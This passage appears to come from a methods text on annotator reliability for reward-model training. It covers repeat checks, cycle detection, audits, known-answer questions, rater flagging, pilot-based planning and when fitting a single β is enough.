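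*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) notes that repeats also take time and money, and that the longer workload can make annotators tired or careless. An alternative is to look for cycles, in which a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Someone with unusual but stable tastes produces none, so cycles are evidence of noise even if no pair appears twice. They are a weak signal, because a rater who chooses at random among three items produces a cycle only a quarter of the time, but would contradict half of all repeated choices.

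### Checks on individual annotators

The linked set gives much better estimates for the panel than for any one rater. With 20 repeats, the standard error of a single rater's consistency is about ten percentage points, so deciding whether to retrain or dismiss someone takes more evidence.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare repeats with expert audits. In their model, an annotator judges carefully with probability η and otherwise picks at random. Even a careful judgment can change on a repeat, and δ measures how often:

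P(same choice on a repeat) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

If δ is 0.1, a fully careful annotator repeats 95% of choices, and one who is careful 80% of the time repeats 86%. Telling the two apart with a 5% chance of each kind of error takes about 110 repeats. An audit is less informative because a careful annotator and an expert may simply prefer different answers. If the expert and both annotators would each pick the more popular answer 85% of the time when careful, the expert agrees with the fully careful annotator on 74.5% of pairs and with the less careful one on 69.6%. Telling the annotators apart then takes about 900 audited labels.

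The advantage of repeats depends on a small δ. With a δ of 0.64, Liu and colleagues' formula predicts that fully careful raters would repeat only 68% of their choices, the same rate observed in the three-day repeat described earlier. A company would then need about 1,900 repeats. The company also cannot use the repeat rate to estimate η and δ separately. A rater with an η of 0.8 and a δ of 0.1 repeats 86% of choices, and so does a fully careful rater whose harder pairs give a δ of 0.28. Comparing raters is fairer when they label the same pairs. Paying a bonus for consistency is also risky, because raters can easily earn it by always choosing the longer answer.

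Questions with known answers can catch some of the annotators who pass a consistency check by following such a rule. They work best for facts and obvious mistakes, because marking answers "correct" or "incorrect" on matters of taste would penalize unusual preferences. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) adapts the idea for annotators who work with an AI assistant. On some tasks, the assistant is set to suggest a wrong label, and annotators earn a bonus for correcting it. This detects people who accept whatever the assistant suggests, whom ordinary known-answer questions would miss if the assistant usually gets them right.

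For ratings, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest flagging raters in the most extreme 5% on severity or centrality. This helps decide whom to look at first, but it flags about 5% of any large panel, however good the panel is. A flag should therefore prompt a closer look at the rater's labels, not automatic removal.

### Planning from imprecise components

A small pilot gives imprecise estimates of the variance components, but the best plan may still be clear. In the invented example, a pilot with five raters, 50 outputs and two occasions gave an estimate of 0.20 for rater taste, with a standard error of 0.05. The table shows how the two original plans would compare if the true value were two standard errors lower or higher.

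| True rater taste | Four raters, one occasion | One rater, four occasions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.49 |

Four raters are better in every row, but by varying amounts. Messing's simulations support relying on the ranking of the plans more than on the exact figures. In the standard simulation, the D-study identified the most useful design change every time. In a test with real data, a small pilot led to the same broad recommendations as a study eight times its size.

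The estimate of severity is less certain with so few raters, so a developer should be cautious about any plan that depends on it. For AI judges, Kishore recommends testing six to ten wordings of the instructions, which are easy to add. If only a few models are suitable as judges, the developer can treat them as fixed and limit the conclusions to that panel.

### When fitting beta alone is enough

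The Stanford AIMS Lab recommends adding a term to a model only if it changes the conclusion that matters, such as a ranking. An extra term can reduce bias, but it has to be estimated, and with little data a simpler model may give more reliable results.

Many developers can fit a single β, or leave it at 1 and let the reward scores absorb it, if they use one type of feedback, have screened the raters, assign pairs at random and want one reward function for everyone. Rater severity then cancels in the comparisons, and moderate differences in care between raters change the scores more than their order. Correcting for individual raters made little or no difference to pairwise accuracy in *PEBS* or in the real data that Shejole and colleagues used.

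A single β is riskier when some raters may be answering at random, when the developer combines comparisons with ratings or demonstrations, or when new raters arrive at the same time as a new model. It is also unsuitable for personalization, because it ignores the differences between raters that personalization depends on. The developer can use the linked set to test whether a single β is enough, by fitting the reward model once with one β and once with a separate β and tastes for each rater, then checking both versions on held-out pairs. If they predict the labels equally well and select the same outputs, the simpler one is enough.
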